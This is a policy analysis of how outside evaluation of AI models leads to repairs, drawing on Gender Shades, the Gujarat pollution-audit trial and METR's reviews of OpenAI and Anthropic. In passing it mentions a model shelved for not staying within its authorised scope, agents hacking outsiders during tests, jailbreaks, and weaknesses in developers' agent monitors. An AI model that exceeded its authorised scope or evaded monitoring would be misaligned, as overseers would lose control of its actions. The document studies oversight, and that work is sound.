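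Nobody can yet quantify both the harm this testing does and the harm it prevents. The developers and evaluators haven't published the victims' losses, and Irregular hasn't said how many simulations it ran. METR has said only that a first scan of its own evaluations found no agents hacking outsiders. There is also no count of the flaws that developers fixed because an outsider reported them, or of the harm those fixes prevented. Evaluators could supply some of the missing data by publishing how many high-risk tests they run each year, how many go wrong and how many of the flaws they report get fixed.

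## How far can enabling measures steer AI development toward safety?

An outside test makes an AI model safer only if the tester finds a flaw and can report it, and the developer, or someone with power over the developer, then acts on it. Safe harbours encourage people to test and report, and privileged access helps them find more flaws, but neither obliges anyone to fix them.

### From permission to repair

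Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws. Outsiders look for 40 of them and find half of those. They report 80 per cent of what they find, because some testers fear a lawsuit, and the developer repairs a quarter of the flaws it hears about:

100 × 40% × 50% × 80% × 25% = 4 repairs

These numbers are illustrative, and the table varies them.

| | Tested for | Found | Reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
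| At first | 40 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| A safe harbour doubles testing | 80 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Outsiders test for every flaw | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| No extra testing, but the developer repairs three-quarters of reported flaws | 40 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Double the testing, and the developer repairs three-quarters | 80 | 40 | 32 | 24 |

The safe harbour doubles the number of repairs, but 92 flaws remain. Even if outsiders tested for every flaw, 90 would remain. Getting the developer to repair three-quarters of the reported flaws would remove more flaws than that with no extra testing. If the developer already repaired nearly every reported flaw, more testing would help more than pushing for repairs. So the value of enabling measures depends heavily on how developers respond to reports.

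The calculation treats the four steps as independent, which they aren't. A developer that expects outsiders to look for flaws may repair them before release, and repeated reports of the same flaw may embarrass it into acting. Too many reports could also overwhelm the staff who read them.

### Companies named in an audit

The best-known evidence that a public audit can change AI products concerns a study called Gender Shades. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female, and found that it made by far the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. They sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them in public two months later. They needed no privileged access because they used the same interface as paying customers.

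Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. At Microsoft, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5. The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. Amazon's software misjudged 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5 per cent.

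The comparison suggests that naming companies works, but it isn't an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and the three named companies may have been planning new versions anyway. The fixes were also narrow, since a US government study in 2019 found that many programs for matching faces, a different task, still produced far more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

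The flaw that Gender Shades found was unusually easy to act on. Customers could understand it, the companies could apparently reduce it by training on more varied photographs, and each company knew that its rivals had received the same bad publicity. Anyone with the test photographs could also check whether the fix had worked. A finding that a model might deceive its supervisors has few of these advantages.

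### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill, as AI developers often do now. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change this for half of 473 factories. The reform had four parts:

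- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59 per cent. The reform made false reports of compliance 80 per cent less likely. Audit firms that worked for factories in both systems reported more honestly about those in the reformed one, so their honesty depended partly on the system they worked under.

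The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure based on how much emissions vary between factories. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, so a few very dirty factories account for much of the drop. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

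The most relevant finding for AI is that only the dirtiest factories cut their emissions, and these also had the most to fear from the regulator. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power or water in over 70 per cent of cases. For factories less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent of cases. Better audits apparently changed a factory's behaviour only if a truthful report was likely to lead to a penalty.

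Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the reform mattered most, because they introduced the parts as a package, but auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy. The trial also lasted only two years, and the technicians might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be awkward because few organisations are qualified and an evaluator needs months to get to know a developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Repeating the readings is harder for AI than for chimney emissions, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. A second team could re-examine the same evidence, and a regulator would learn something from any disagreement.

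### What AI developers have changed

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download and alter, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to see whether it could become dangerous in biology or hacking. It also asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones. For example, OpenAI added laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes to the training data, because an important test required the model to find such mistakes. The advice made the simulated attack more realistic.

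The remaining urgent recommendation was that OpenAI explain when it would classify a model as highly capable and therefore in need of stronger safeguards. OpenAI first described a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it didn't reveal them, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to them.

OpenAI had also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI's own paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in other downloadable models, and gave its findings as part of the reason for going ahead. METR's summary appeared in October, more than two months after the release.

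METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, was a smaller success. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and had reported that none of them believed it met this threshold. Five had at first given answers that suggested it might. Anthropic contacted all five, but one never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no".

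METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. Both versions included the more serious criticisms. For instance, the lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent gave the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and months of customer use without any credible report that the model was substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Some of the evidence that the release was safe was therefore available only because the model had already been released, and relying on such evidence would be reckless with a model that turned out to be dangerous.

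Ordinary software flaws seem to get the quickest response. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent.

These cases show that developers listen to evaluators, but they changed things that were easy to change, such as a test, a sentence or a piece of code. None of these changes is known to have delayed a release.

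### What a finding of unacceptable risk would trigger

Developers sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI decided this after internal tests, before it had signed its agreements with embedded evaluators. An outside evaluator that found the same problem could have urged OpenAI to wait, but couldn't have forced it to.

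The table sets out what would follow if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | Who can stop the model | Does anyone have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Publish, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Publish its conclusions, subject to redactions | OpenAI | No |
| British and American government institutes | Warn the developer, and sometimes publish | The developer | No |
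| California's SB 53 | Whatever its contract with the developer allows | The developer | No, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| EU AI Act, if the Commission appointed the evaluator | Report to the Commission | The developer or the Commission | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model |

Of these arrangements, only European law gives anyone other than the developer the power to act, and the Commission has never used that power against a model. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they release it, but they make that judgement themselves.

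The American government can also intervene by other means, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 after Amazon apparently found a narrow jailbreak. An outsider's finding may therefore lead to no action or to a complete shutdown, and neither the developer nor the evaluator can predict which from any published rule. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid would add several milder steps between inaction and a shutdown.

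More government testing wouldn't necessarily fill the gap. In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that would give federal agencies early access to new models, but a bad test result might not have blocked a release. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and contrasts AI with medicines, which federal rules require companies to put through clinical trials.

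Some developers have internal bodies that could respond to a warning. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not done so by the time the August 2026 report came out.

### Is exposure enough?

Some people think enabling measures could be enough on their own, because developers depend on their reputation. Customers, investors and employees can leave a company that ignores a credible warning. Gender Shades supports this view, since three companies improved their products though no law required them to. Trust also has commercial value. Hatheway cites a survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 per cent of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent evaluation would build confidence.

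Developers have also accepted more public scrutiny over time without a law requiring it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could still veto METR's reviews entirely. By October it had given up its veto over METR's findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the company's wish to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making" as one reason.

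Reputational pressure works best on flaws that customers notice and care about. A company might switch supplier if its coding assistant writes bad code, but it has much less reason to switch because the model might help a stranger make a pathogen, since the stranger's victims would bear nearly all of the harm. The Gujarat trial is consistent with this, as factories kept polluting when accurate audits showed moderately bad results. However, the auditors reported to the regulator, not the public, so the trial didn't test the effect of publicity.

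Current evaluations also put less competitive pressure on companies than Gender Shades did. Buolamwini and Gebru ranked three rival companies on the same test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four developers but avoided inviting comparisons between them, so no company had to worry about coming last.

Timing is another weakness. METR's list of publications dates its summary of the pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Customers and journalists could then react to the findings, but they couldn't use them to argue for a delay. The delay in publishing may not matter much for a flaw that the developer can repair after launch, but it matters a great deal for downloadable weights.

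### Evaluation as preparation for binding rules

A more modest claim is that enabling measures produce the knowledge lawmakers need. A government can't sensibly ban models above a certain level of danger until someone can measure that level. Outside evaluators are developing the methods, and they can also check whether companies keep an agreement. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he called them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

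Facial recognition offers a partial precedent. Civil-rights groups and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the Gender Shades study in letters about police use of the technology. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, restricted or banned its use by public bodies, and members of Congress proposed national limits. The study was only one influence among several, since civil-liberties groups were already campaigning against police surveillance, but it gave them numbers that a company couldn't easily dismiss.

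Enabling measures can become a substitute for the binding rules they were supposed to lead to. Reuters reports that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. The White House accord suggested that regulation wasn't coming for now. A politician who wants to avoid a fight with the industry can say that evaluators are already looking into the problem.

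Gujarat's experience before the trial is also discouraging. The state had required audits for more than a decade, but the regulator trusted them so little that its reviews were mostly a formality. Industry even asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up, but the court refused. The state could punish polluters and had a steady supply of reports, but the reports were too unreliable to use.

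AI evaluators could end up producing good reports that no authority has the power to use. Lawmakers also can't learn from evidence they never see. Anthropic, for example, removed most of what METR found most informative from the public version of its November 2026 assessment. Enabling measures are therefore most likely to lead to binding rules if a public authority can read the confidential evidence and legislators commit to a date for deciding what to do with it.

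### Credibility without change

Critics fear that evaluators mainly make developers look responsible. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to refuse the job.

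The old audit system in Gujarat is the best evidence for this fear. It had certified auditors, limits on how long one firm could audit the same factory, and severe penalties for cheating, yet the audits reported that most of the factories over the particulate limit were complying with it. A regulator or neighbour who believed the audits would have been worse informed than one who had never read them.

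METR's record looks different from that of Gujarat's auditors. It has written that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and, in November 2026, that the company's public report understated how fast AI was speeding up its research. An evaluator that existed only to reassure people would be unlikely to publish such criticism. SE Gyges also wrote a month before Anthropic and METR announced their terms, which give METR more freedom to publish than it had in the spring. Friendships with staff can help an evaluator learn what isn't written down, although they may also make it gentler.

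The critics' case is stronger on release decisions. METR's criticism has changed documents and test methods, but nothing public suggests that it has changed whether or when a developer released a model. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. That is worthwhile, but it doesn't give evaluators authority over releases, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

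On this evidence, enabling measures do more than make a developer's safety claims look good, but they don't replace rules that bind the developer. A simple way to test whether they are becoming cosmetic would be to track which of the evaluators' recommendations the developer carries out. If it carries out the easy ones every year and declines the burdensome ones, readers should trust its safety claims less, however many evaluators it invites.

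### What would turn findings into action

Publication rights cost a government nothing and give developers more reason to heed warnings. They would work better if evaluators published a list of unresolved recommendations, with the developer's reasons for rejecting each one, as METR roughly did for gpt-oss. Repeating tests, as Raji and Buolamwini did, would also help. In 2026 METR staff found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and a second test would show how many of those weaknesses the companies had fixed. Apollo Research wants outsiders who assess a training run to examine how the developer responded to warning signs, which would serve the same purpose.

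**Release conditions** tie a model's release to what evaluators find. A mild version would require a developer to resolve every urgent finding before release or explain publicly why it hadn't. OpenAI would then have had to reveal its thresholds for gpt-oss, or defend keeping them secret, before anyone could download the model. A stricter version would delay release until a regulator had considered any urgent finding. Evaluators shouldn't be able to delay a release on their own, because they make mistakes and developers need somewhere to appeal. Stricter conditions would also give developers more reason to choose lenient evaluators, so these conditions would need to be paired with reforms like Gujarat's.

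Liability makes it expensive for a developer to ignore a tester's warning, as long as an injured person can use the tester's report in court. The threat of a lawsuit deters developers only if victims can trace their injuries to the model and the developer has enough money to pay, so it is much weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

With insurance, a developer would pay for a risk before it caused harm. If an evaluator found a flaw with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 million in claims, an insurer would have to charge about $1 million a year extra to cover it. A developer that could repair the flaw for $400,000 would save money by doing so. The insurer would also want an honest evaluation, because it would lose money on a flattering one. But if the policy covered only the first $100 million of a disaster that cost $50 billion, the premium would reflect 0.2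 per cent of the harm.

Public buyers can set safety conditions through procurement without new restrictions on all developers. A health service, for example, could refuse to buy a chatbot unless its developer had given an independent evaluator access and fixed any serious flaws the evaluator found. The buyer could choose the evaluator and add the cost to the contract, which would remove the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits. But developers that didn't want the contract could ignore the condition, and it wouldn't cover models used only inside the company that developed them.
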